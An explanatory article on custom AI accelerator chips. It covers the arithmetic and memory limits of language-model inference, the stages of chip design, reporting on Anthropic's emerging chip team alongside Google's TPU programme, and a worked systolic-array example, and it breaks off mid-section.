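# Anthropic's chip team and the custom AI chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

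## What a custom AI chip is and how one is made

A custom AI chip is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly, designed by a company for its own workloads. Most AI developers instead buy accelerators, usually the general-purpose graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell to anyone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Google has designed eight generations of its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also have chip programmes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 5 August 2026 that it would design a chip too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

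### The arithmetic of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. The chip uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. The remaining work, such as rescaling numbers between layers, adds few operations by comparison. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* puts the ratio of matrix operations to other operations at about 8,000 to 1 for Llama 70B, an open model from Meta.

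Model designers have a reason to prefer matrix multiplication. When the sides of two matrices double in length, multiplying them takes eight times the arithmetic but moves only four times the data, so bigger models make it easier to keep a chip busy. This is much of the reason matrix multiplication dominates, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

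Training and inference use the same matrices differently. Training computes the weights from data. The chip runs each token forward through the model, then works backward to find how each weight should change, which takes about six operations per weight per token in total, against two for inference. It processes a very large batch of tokens together, so each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens, and nobody is waiting for any one of them. Training also needs much more memory capacity. For a model with 13 billion weights, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives about 40 gigabytes (GB) for the weights, 100 GB for the training algorithm's bookkeeping and some 2,500 GB for intermediate results. Running the finished model takes 26 GB for the weights, plus a cache.

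Inference, the running of a finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt all at once, which resembles training. In decode, the user waits while the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) trace most of current accelerators' inefficiency to decode.

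### Why memory speed limits decode

A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and stores each in one byte, so that it occupies 100 GB. Nvidia gives its current Rubin GPU 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator, and a reading speed of 19.2 terabytes per second. In ordinary decode the chip has to read every weight once to produce one token for one user:

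100 GB ÷ 19,200 GB per second ≈ 5.2 milliseconds

That is the minimum for one pass over the weights on this chip, so a single user who gets one token from each pass gets at most about 190 tokens per second. Software can raise that ceiling by shrinking the model or skipping some of its weights. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a quicker method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in one pass, so that a pass can yield more than one token. The arithmetic takes far less time than the reading. At the 17.5 quadrillion operations per second that Nvidia lists for one-byte numbers, 200 billion operations need about 0.011 milliseconds. The arithmetic units therefore stand idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would change nothing. (Nvidia's engineers also quote a peak of 22 terabytes per second, which would cut the minimum to about 4.5 milliseconds.)

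Operators soften the limit by batching, that is, by serving many users in the same pass so that each weight, once read, does work for all of them. In the example the arithmetic would catch up with the reading at about 450 simultaneous users. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, and the chip has to reread that cache for every new token. The full minimum is then:

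time per step = (weights + number of users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model works this out for Llama 2-13B on eight of Google's older TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens in each conversation. At one token per step, one user gets at most about 200 tokens per second. Sixteen users together get about 790, only about four times as much, and the weights and caches then fill the memory of all eight chips. If the model's designers make the cache five times smaller, 64 users fit and the maximum total rises to about 3,760 tokens per second. Meta made a change of this kind in later Llama models. This is a simple case of co-design, which means choosing features of the model and chip together, though here only the model changed.

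Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's GPUs gained 80-fold in arithmetic speed (on 64-bit numbers) between 2012 and 2022 but only 17-fold in memory bandwidth. Moving data also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on them takes a few picojoules. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the roughly thousandfold gap matters more than the exact values.

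### What a custom chip can leave out

The standard argument for specialised hardware is that it avoids work an ordinary processor has to do. To multiply two lists of numbers, an ordinary processor must also decode instructions, advance a loop counter, test the counter and jump back to the start of the loop. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes this extra work as partly wasted effort. A circuit that only multiplies lists skips it. Specialised hardware could be orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, according to *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016).

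A custom chip cannot make gains of that size over a modern GPU, which already contains specialised matrix circuits. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk, puts the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction at 20 times the energy of a simple multiply-and-add. For Nvidia's matrix instructions, which each do much more arithmetic, the overhead is only 16% to 22% of the energy of the arithmetic. A custom chip that eliminated this overhead would save perhaps a fifth of that energy.

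Some of a GPU's circuits have no use in a language model. Nvidia's Rubin can do 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation, and it also has circuits for decoding video and for splitting one GPU among several workloads. A custom chip can leave these out. More importantly, it can change the proportions of what remains. In April 2026 Google announced one TPU mainly for training, the 8t, and another mainly for inference, the 8i. The table compares the figures in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) with Nvidia's for Rubin. The last column divides arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth.

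| Chip | Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers (quadrillion operations per second) | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t (training) | 12.6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | about 1,930 |
| TPU 8i (inference) | 10.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | about 1,170 |
| Nvidia Rubin (both) | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | about 1,820 |

Rubin's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is close to that of the 8t, Google's training chip. The 8i, Google's inference chip, has about 40% less arithmetic for each byte it can read, and three times as much fast on-chip memory as the 8t. Rubin still reads memory more than twice as fast as the 8i. The 8i's possible advantage is that Google pays for less arithmetic hardware that would sit idle during decode. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each chip costs to buy and run.

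Groq, a chip company whose design Nvidia now sells in racks alongside Rubin, went much further. Software plans every clock cycle of its chip in advance, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes, and working data stays in fast memory on the chip. The chip has no caches and no circuits for settling competing requests as they arise. So a developer can now buy specialised inference hardware from Nvidia, which weakens the case for designing its own.

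Groq's history also shows the risk of specialisation. Groq and Cerebras, another chip company, both set out to do without external memory. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the memory on the chips, and both companies had to add external memory. Designers who leave a chip with little spare arithmetic capacity are making a similar bet on how models will work. Diffusion models, which produce all their tokens in one step and then refine them, would need more arithmetic but no more bandwidth, so they would run poorly on a chip that had given up arithmetic capacity for bandwidth. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are the better choice for stable workloads at high volume, while GPUs remain the flexible default. Stability is the hard condition to meet, because designers have to commit to a chip before they know what the models will look like.

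### From specification to working chip

In the first stage, architects decide how much arithmetic the chip will have and in which number formats, how much memory will sit beside it, and how chips will connect to each other. They test these choices in a performance model, a program that estimates how fast particular AI models would run, and then produce a specification. The typical failure is a wrong forecast of the workload. No later stage will catch this mistake, because a team can build the chip exactly as specified even when the specification is wrong for the workload.

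Logic designers then write the specification as code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), which defines what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Teams license finished blocks, called IP, for standard jobs such as connecting to memory, rather than writing all the code from scratch. Mistakes tend to occur where blocks from different teams or vendors meet. A late change to the RTL requires a lot of rework because every later step depends on it, so programmes set a date after which the code is frozen.

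Verification is the check, before manufacture, that the design does what its specification says. Engineers run the design in simulation, use formal methods to prove that a property holds for every possible input, and load the design onto reprogrammable chips that imitate it fast enough to run real software. This work produces evidence of whether the design meets its specification and a list of bugs to fix. The main danger is a bug in a case that nobody thought to test. Harry Foster, in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, says that 60% to 70% of a chip project's engineering effort goes into verification and that companies new to chip design often underestimate it. (Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has an interest in that view.)

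Physical design turns the code into a layout file that describes the chip's geometry. Software places billions of transistors and routes the wires between them, while engineers correct its mistakes and add circuits that let the factory test each chip. A signal may arrive too late for its clock tick, or a region may draw more power than its wires can carry. Some of these faults require a change in the logic, which then has to be verified again.

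At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The foundry uses it to make masks, the patterned plates through which it prints the circuit. Foster puts the cost of a set at tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge process. After tape-out, nobody can patch the hardware. Software can sometimes work around a fault, but otherwise the company needs a respin, which means a corrected layout, new masks and new wafers. Teams can still be tempted to tape out with known gaps in verification to meet the schedule.

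Manufacturing produces silicon wafers, which the foundry cuts into individual chips, or dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. A larger die is more likely to have a defect, and the printing equipment limits its size, which is why Nvidia assembles Rubin from two dies. The foundry is not responsible for checking the customer's logic, so it can make every die exactly as the layout describes and still deliver a useless chip.

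In packaging, the foundry or a specialist firm mounts the dies next to stacks of HBM (Rubin has eight) and wires them together at very fine spacing. One bad connection can waste good dies and expensive memory, and heat is a constant problem. Supply may be a bigger problem, since both HBM and the most common advanced packaging process are scarce, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

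Bring-up begins when the first packaged chips reach the laboratory. Engineers power them on, test each part and work up to running real models. They then list the faults and decide whether to ship the chip, work around the problems or respin it. The worst surprises come from interactions. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail when firmware, power management and real workloads run together on one chip, even if every block is correct and every planned check passes.

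Respins are normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on chip projects said their first silicon was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at around 30%. The 2026 figure comes from 320 chip respondents, and the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so it is only roughly comparable with figures from earlier decades. But even if the true rate were several times higher, a company planning its first chip should expect to make it at least twice.

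Programmers develop the chip's software during most of this process. They write a compiler, which translates AI models into instructions for the chip, and hand-tune the most important routines. They can start on simulated hardware long before the chip exists. If the software is inadequate, models will run more slowly than the hardware allows. Google's TPUs show how much work this takes. Native support for PyTorch, the framework many developers use to write their models, was still in preview when Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs.

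The last stage, volume production, supplies a steady flow of tested chips in working servers. Yield can be lower than expected, a memory or packaging supplier can fail to meet demand, and rare faults may not appear until many thousands of chips are running. The AI models the chip was designed for may also have changed by then.

### Degrees of in-house design

Companies use "in-house" for very different shares of this work. At one end, the customer specifies a chip and a design partner such as Broadcom or Marvell turns the specification into something a foundry can make. At the other, the customer does nearly all the design and deals with the foundry directly. Many arrangements fall in between, and the division of labour varies by contract, but the usual pattern looks like this:

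| Work | Partner completes the chip | Shared design | Nearly all in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Customer, with the partner's advice | Customer | Customer |
| Logic of the arithmetic core | Customer or partner | Customer | Customer |
| Connections to memory and other chips | Partner | Partner or IP vendors | Customer, with licensed IP |
| Physical design | Partner | Split | Customer |
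| Foundry and packaging orders | Partner | Either | Customer |
| Compiler and other software | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The partner mainly brings design blocks and processes that have worked before. Broadcom offers IP and its own design process for stacking dies. Its agreement with Meta covers silicon, packaging and the network between chips, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Lands Major Meta AI Silicon Win with Multi-Generation MTIA Deal*. Marvell's *Custom Compute in the AI Era* says the partner also keeps production volume and yield in step with demand. In return, the customer pays the partner's margin and gives up some control over the schedule and the details. A customer that takes the work back saves the margin, but the risk of a failed tape-out or a poor yield moves to its own team, which may never have shipped a chip together. A company can hold authority over a design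 without doing all of the work. Anthropic says in one job listing that it has "decided to take design authority" over its hardware, and in the same listing it describes the programme as deliberately "partner-heavy".

In every column, outside companies make the wafers and the memory. AI developers do not own leading-edge foundries, so they depend on TSMC or Samsung for wafers, and they buy their HBM from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. The memory makers are also becoming a kind of design partner. Marvell is working with all three on custom HBM, in which the bottom layer of the stack and its connection to the accelerator are smaller and use less power. Companies with custom chips are still affected by the memory shortage. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage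 will last at least until the end of 2027.

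## Anthropic's chip team: statements, job listings and press reports

Anthropic is near the start of that process. It has confirmed that it is building a chip design team, and its job listings describe the work in some detail, but it has not announced a chip. The more specific claims, including those about a foundry, a power rating and a production volume, come from unnamed sources in press reports, and several of them conflict.

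### From exploration to confirmation

In April 2026, Reuters was the first to report that Anthropic was exploring a chip of its own, though it might still decide only to buy chips. The report, in the version published by NDTV (2026), cited three sources, one of whom said that the company had neither committed to a design nor put together a team. Anthropic declined to comment. Earlier that week, it had signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, and had announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

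By the start of July Anthropic had hired Clive Chan, an engineer who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. On 2 July, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people with direct knowledge of the project, who said that early work had begun and that Samsung was a potential manufacturing partner. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) adds, from the same report, that Anthropic had not decided what the chip would be for, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and could still abandon the effort. Architects settle those questions before they write a specification, so in July the project was at the very beginning of the first stage. Talking to a foundry that early is reasonable, because the choice of manufacturing process limits what the architects can plan.

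Within two weeks, on 14 July, Zafar (2026) relayed a stronger claim in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, that Samsung had already secured the contract and that the deal would help its foundry business reverse a deficit. Anthropic has not confirmed this. In October the trade press still described Samsung as "on the verge" of a deal, so the July claim was probably premature.

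On Wednesday 5 August, an Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was building an in-house silicon team. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* describes this as the company's first public acknowledgement of the effort. The spokesperson said that Anthropic would co-design hardware and models so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need". A Reuters report published by The Standard adds that Anthropic was hiring engineers from across the hardware and software stack. Anthropic gave no timeline and did not say how it would have the chips made.

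Reuters presented the move as a response to the shortage of AI chips. That motive is plausible, but Anthropic's own statement gives speed and efficiency as the reasons, and a job listing for a programme manager adds cost and reliability. A custom chip would help more with efficiency than with the shortage, because it would still need HBM and advanced packaging, which are the parts in short supply. If Samsung made the chip, Anthropic would at least not be competing for TSMC's wafers.

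### One more chip among several

Anthropic describes custom silicon as the latest step in a "multi-chip approach". According to The Next Web, it already runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's hardware. In August it said that all four companies' technology would remain central to its plans. It had told TechCrunch much the same about chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia in July, when asked about Samsung.

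The contracts are better evidence than the statements, because a company preparing to compete with its suppliers has an obvious reason to reassure them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for TPUs and GPUs at about $800 billion. Reuters' industry sources say that an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars to design, less than a tenth of one percent of that sum. On those figures, Anthropic can pay for a chip design, even a failed one, without changing its purchases from anyone else. It could not easily replace those purchases within a few years.

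Adding another kind of chip would also mean more software work. Anthropic's programmers would have to maintain a compiler and hand-tuned routines for its own chip alongside those for the hardware it buys. Google and Amazon can spread the software work for their chips over many customers, whereas Anthropic would be the only user of its own.

The Next Web calls the planned chip a fifth option that Anthropic "controls entirely". Anthropic's job listings do not support that description.

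### What the job listings show

Anthropic's most detailed account of its chip programme is in its job listings for a Silicon Engineer and for a Technical Program Manager, Silicon, which mostly agree with each other. Job listings are fairly good evidence of what a company intends, since candidates would soon notice if the work did not exist, but they are poor evidence of progress.

Anthropic (2026) advertised the engineering role in eight fields: front-end design (writing the RTL), verification, physical design, design for test, analog and mixed-signal circuits, foundry technology, design software, and packaging. The pay is $320,000 to $485,000 a year. Each engineer will be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface", and must have contributed personally to a chip that reached tape-out and shipped. Experience with machine learning accelerators is preferred but not required,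 so people who have built processors for phones or networks can also qualify. This suggests that Anthropic values experience finishing a chip more than experience with accelerators.

Architecture is not one of the eight fields, although the engineers would contribute to architectural discussions from the perspective of their speciality. Anthropic may already have had architects or been recruiting them separately. Nothing in the listing suggests that the company meant to leave the architecture to a partner.

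The sample projects in the same listing show where Anthropic expects its own work to end. An engineer might:

- write the specification for the circuits that do the arithmetic, and defend the choice of number formats against the alternatives;
- set up the process for producing RTL from scratch, then hand releases to an "ASIC partner" on a fixed schedule (an ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is the industry's general term for a custom chip);
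- lay out one critical block in-house, quickly and repeatedly, to learn how much power and area it really needs, and pass the results back to the architects;
- choose licensed blocks for the chip's physical connections, and test them on the first silicon;
- agree with the partner on how to hand over the factory tests.

This is close to the shared arrangement, in which the customer writes the logic of the arithmetic core and the partner does much of the physical design. The stated purpose of the in-house layout work is to give the architects realistic numbers early, before a partner's layout reveals that a block is too large or too hot. To do the whole physical design itself, the team would need many more people than Anthropic describes.

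In the programme manager's listing, Anthropic justifies its chip work by calling hardware "one of the most direct levers we have on capability, cost, and reliability". It then makes the statement about design authority. In engineering, the design authority approves a design and any change to it but need not draw the design, so Anthropic could hold that role and still use contractors heavily. Anthropic also assigns its silicon engineers to decide "where we take design authority versus rely on partners", so it apparently means to hold authority over only some parts of the chip and leave others to suppliers, and in August it had not finished deciding which.

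The programme manager will run contracts with four kinds of outside company: firms that sell chip-design services, vendors of licensed blocks, the foundry, and firms that package and test chips. Anthropic will therefore deal with the foundry directly, whereas some customers have a design partner complete the chip and place the orders. This gives Anthropic more control over cost and supply, but someone there has to notice when one supplier's delay is about to hold up another. The manager's tasks also include tracking possible vendors and driving their evaluation to a decision, so some of these suppliers were still candidates when Anthropic posted the listing.

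Anthropic tells applicants for the programme manager job that "there is no process to inherit". At an established chip company, a new programme manager takes over milestone definitions, a calendar of design reviews, a system for releasing new versions of the RTL, and a record of how long each step took last time. The person Anthropic hires will have to create the definitions, calendar and release system, and will have to schedule work from architecture definition through verification and tape-out to the production ramp without a record from an earlier Anthropic project.

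Anthropic's job listings suggest it knows that chip programmes can run late. For a role paying $365,000 to $435,000 a year, it wants at least eight years' experience running chip programmes or in an equivalent role, and asks applicants to describe a past programme "including where it slipped and what you did about it". It wants engineers to have "a realistic relationship with schedules". Anthropic also expects both kinds of recruit to use Claude in their work, and SiliconANGLE found a separate listing for someone to build simulations in which Claude can learn to verify chip designs.

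### Amir Salek and the talks with MatX

Experienced hires can make up for some of the missing process. On 21 August Anthropic announced that it had hired Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom-chip programme. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Salek ran the TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations. Google didn't announce the seventh until 2025, so "delivered" presumably includes designs still under way when Salek left. Salek joined Anthropic's compute team and reports to James Bradbury.

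The appointment is among the best-established facts about the programme, since Anthropic announced it, and it fits the job listings. Google designed its TPUs with Broadcom's help, and OpenAI, where Chan worked, engaged Broadcom in 2024 to help with its first chip. Anthropic's two best-known chip recruits have therefore both worked in programmes where a customer set the direction and a partner did much of the implementation, though neither hire shows how far Anthropic's design has progressed.

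According to Sacra's *Anthropic's $7B MatX Interest*, Anthropic also considered acquiring MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, for about $7 billion, before the talks ended and turned toward a possible partnership. The evidence is thin. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, briefly summarizes other sources and does not say who first reported the talks or when they took place. Anthropic has not confirmed them.

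A price of $7 billion would have been about 75% more than the valuation of around $4 billion at which MatX was reportedly trying to raise money in August 2026. It would also have been 14 times the usual estimate for designing one advanced chip. If the price is right, Anthropic presumably thought it was short of things it could not quickly get by funding its own design, such as a team that already works together, a design in progress, or a year or two of time. Sacra reaches a similar conclusion and points to reported talks over another chip start-up, Tenstorrent, at $8 billion to $10 billion. A partnership would give Anthropic less control over the team but would let it use MatX's work for some parts of a chip and other suppliers for the rest.

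### The October report of a Samsung chip

A much more specific account appeared on 8 October in HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian article *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), which described an Anthropic accelerator designed and implemented by Broadcom and made on SF2, Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Four days later, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* reposted the same specification from the hardware site TechPowerUp. Both give an initial run of about 200,000 chips, about 4,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, a power rating of 1,300 watts, and either 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E, a type of HBM. HardverFokusz.hu adds that Samsung would make the chips in South Korea and use its own packaging process to mount them beside the memory.

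Neither outlet names a source, and the matching figures suggest a common origin, so the two articles count as one report. It is best treated as a rumour. Its numbers can still be tested for consistency, starting with power:

200,000 chips × 1,300 W = 260 MW

For comparison, Broadcom is to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of TPU capacity from 2027 through 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The rumoured chips would come to:

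260 MW ÷ 3,500 MW ≈ 7.4%

The two quantities may not measure the same thing. A chip's power rating covers only the chip package, and the chip often draws less. A data centre also needs power for host processors, network equipment and fans or pumps, and loses some in converting electricity. inter.capital does not say whether the 3.5 GW refers to chips, servers or whole buildings. If it refers to buildings, and everything else adds 50% to the accelerators' power, the rumoured chips would need 390 MW, or about 11% of the TPU capacity. Either way, the first run would be a small addition to the hardware Anthropic has already ordered from one supplier.

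Filling 3.5 GW with 1,300-watt chips would take about 2.7 million of them, or 1.8 million with the same allowance for other equipment. That is consistent with Design & Reuse's remark that custom-chip projects usually run to millions of units. Design & Reuse explains the low volume by saying that Anthropic is probably testing whether the project is viable, since a new accelerator also needs its own networking, racks, power supplies and cooling. The low volume raises the cost per chip, because half a billion dollars of design cost comes to $2,500 each over 200,000 chips, compared with $250 each over two million.

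By these performance figures, the chip is modest. Nvidia's Rubin can do more than four times as many operations per second on one-byte numbers (though in a different one-byte format), so all 200,000 chips would do the arithmetic of about 46,000 Rubins. Neither article gives the memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for decode. If the 288 GB version could read its memory as fast as Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, which has the same capacity, it could do about 465 operations for each byte read, against about 910 for Rubin on one-byte numbers. A chip with those proportions would be better suited to producing answers than to training. This is speculation about a rumour, but it shows that the low arithmetic figure is not a reason to dismiss the report.

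The timing and the division of labour are better reasons to doubt the rumour. In July, according to people with direct knowledge, Anthropic had not decided how powerful the chip would be. In August it was advertising for someone to write the specification of the arithmetic circuits and defend the number formats. If it had a firm figure for 8-bit arithmetic by early October, it either settled those questions within about two months of the listing or handed much of the design to Broadcom. Handing over the design would fit the rumour's wording, in which Broadcom handles both design and implementation, but not the job listings, in which Anthropic's own engineers write the core logic and hand it to a partner. The anonymous source may have simplified the division of labour, or Anthropic may be working on more than one design, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

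The choice of Broadcom and Samsung is plausible. Broadcom already supplies Anthropic's TPU capacity. Samsung makes both leading-edge wafers and HBM, so a customer that is short of memory has a reason to bring it foundry work. The day Design & Reuse posted the Anthropic item, it also ran a headline about Samsung wanting foundry orders from AMD in return for HBM. But anyone who follows the industry could have guessed the same pairing, so its plausibility doesn't confirm the rumour.

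### A team of 15 and a prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. The document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is a preliminary prospectus, and its cover warns that the information in it is incomplete and may change. A company can be liable for false statements in a registration statement, so a commitment to a chip there would carry more weight than a spokesperson's comment. The cover pages deal with shares and governance, not chips. The headline figures that reporters drew from the filing concern computing capacity in general and other companies' accelerators. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. (That total is lower than Downing's $800 billion for chip contracts, so the two evidently count different commitments.)

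Having its own data centres may make it easier for Anthropic to deploy its own chip. A company that rents its capacity from Google and Amazon has no obvious place to install a competing accelerator, especially one that needs its own racks and cooling. In its own data centres, Anthropic could design the racks around the chip. But Forlini's report does not connect the two plans, and Anthropic would have reasons to want its own data centres even if it never made a chip.

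Anthropic made its chip team part of its pitch to investors in early November, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. The team has 15 people and is using Claude for engineering and design tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Because Anthropic is about to sell shares, it has an interest in presenting a small team as proof of Claude's power. But the number is believable because it matches the "small number of people" in the August listing.

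Fifteen people is a very small team for a leading-edge accelerator. Spread evenly over the eight fields in the listing, they would come to fewer than two in each, before counting any architects or managers. At the advertised salaries, 15 engineers would cost between $4.8 million and $7.3 million a year, excluding shares and benefits. The higher figure is about 1.5% of the half-billion-dollar estimate for designing a chip. If that estimate is roughly right for Anthropic, most of the money will go to design partners, licensed blocks, software, masks and test wafers, or to staff it has not yet hired. Anthropic accurately describes this as a "partner-heavy program by design".

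### What Anthropic has not disclosed

In early November, three months after the confirmation, Anthropic still had not publicly disclosed the basic facts about the chip. The table compares what the company has said with what others have reported and puts the weakest evidence on the right.

| Question | Anthropic's statements and listings | Reports citing people with knowledge | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
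| Purpose | To run Claude faster and more efficiently | Undecided in July; training and running Claude in November | None |
| Specification | None | Undecided in July | 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 1,300 W, 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E |
| Design partner | An unnamed "ASIC partner" | None | Broadcom |
| Foundry | None | Talks with Samsung | Samsung's 2 nm process |
| Volume | None | None | About 200,000 at first |
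| Date of tape-out or production | None | None | None |

The purpose is the most important gap, because a chip for training needs different proportions from a chip for decode. Several writers have assumed that it will be for inference. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, suggested in July that Anthropic was after cheaper inference and not top performance, and SiliconANGLE thought an inference chip likely because inference is often an AI provider's biggest infrastructure expense. Both were making informed guesses. The listings offer a little support: Anthropic names its inference and kernels teams as partners in co-design, and does not name a training team. (Kernels are the hand-tuned routines that run on the chip.)

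A later report, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), instead describes chips that would help both to train and to run Claude. It relays The Information's November story through a post on X. It also states that Anthropic has not publicly announced a formal chip programme, which overlooks the August confirmation, so its wording is weak evidence. "Train and run" might mean one chip for both jobs, a pair like Google's 8t and 8i, or a reporter's shorthand for AI work.

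No reliable source gives a date for the chip. Anthropic declined to offer a timeline in August, and 24/7 Wall St. noted in November that the state of the designs and the start of production were undisclosed. The best clue is in the programme manager's listing, whose plan starts with "architecture closure", the point at which the architects stop changing the design. The RTL freeze, verification, physical design, tape-out and bring-up come after that.

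## Google's TPUs: measurements published by the designers

Amir Salek, whom Anthropic hired in August, comes from Google's TPU programme, the longest-running custom-chip programme in AI. Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and has announced seven more generations since. Its engineers published measurements of the first chip in 2017 and of the fourth-generation chip in 2023. These two papers give unusually detailed evidence of what Google gained by designing its own accelerators, but both chips are now far out of date. For the newest TPUs, Google has mostly published specifications and its own estimates of price and performance.

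### Why Google started in 2013

Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in its data centres since 2006, but few applications could have used them, and those few could run almost free on spare capacity. In 2013 the engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force Google to double its data centres. As Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google responded by buying GPUs for training and starting a high-priority project to build its own inference chip, with a target of ten times the cost-performance of a GPU.

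The team designed, verified, built and installed the chip in 15 months, partly by keeping its design simple. The TPU was a card that plugged into existing servers, whose main processors sent it instructions, so the team did not have to design circuits to fetch them. The engineers also left out many energy-saving features and any way to skip zeros because they did not have time to add them.

Google already ran the networks the chip was for and knew they could become expensive enough to justify it. Many companies designing a first chip have to guess which networks it will run and whether the expense of running them will justify it.

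### One multiplication in a systolic array

Most of the first TPU's arithmetic takes place in a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours every clock cycle. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by the number arriving from the left, and adds the partial sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the original number to the right. This design is meant to save energy by reading the chip's memory less often.

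A two-by-two grid is enough to show the process. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the chip has to multiply two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), by this matrix.

1. The chip loads the four weights into the four cells, where they stay.
2. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left. The second number enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it meets the partial sum on its way down.
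3. Every cell that has a number to work on does one multiplication and one addition per tick.
4. The finished sums leave from the bottom of each column.

The table follows both inputs through the grid, with finished results in bold.

| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
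| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The answers are (23, 34) and (31, 46). The chip read each input number from memory once and used it twice, and it never had to store a partial sum along the way. The first TPU's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, so each number did 256 multiplications for one read. With all 65,536 cells working at 700 million ticks per second, and counting multiplications and additions separately, the peak speed was:

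65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Real matrices seldom fit the grid, so software cuts them into tiles of 256 by 256 and adds up the results. One of Google's networks used a 600 by 600 matrix, which needs nine tiles and leaves about 39% of their cells without useful weights. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512 by 512 grid would have needed only four tiles for the same matrix, but would have taken 32 microseconds instead of 18, because each tile would have taken four times as long to load.

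### Why the array was often idle

The first TPU kept its weights in ordinary memory chips that it could read at 34 GB per second. Loading one tile of one-byte weights therefore took:

65,536 bytes ÷ 34 GB per second ≈ 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 ticks

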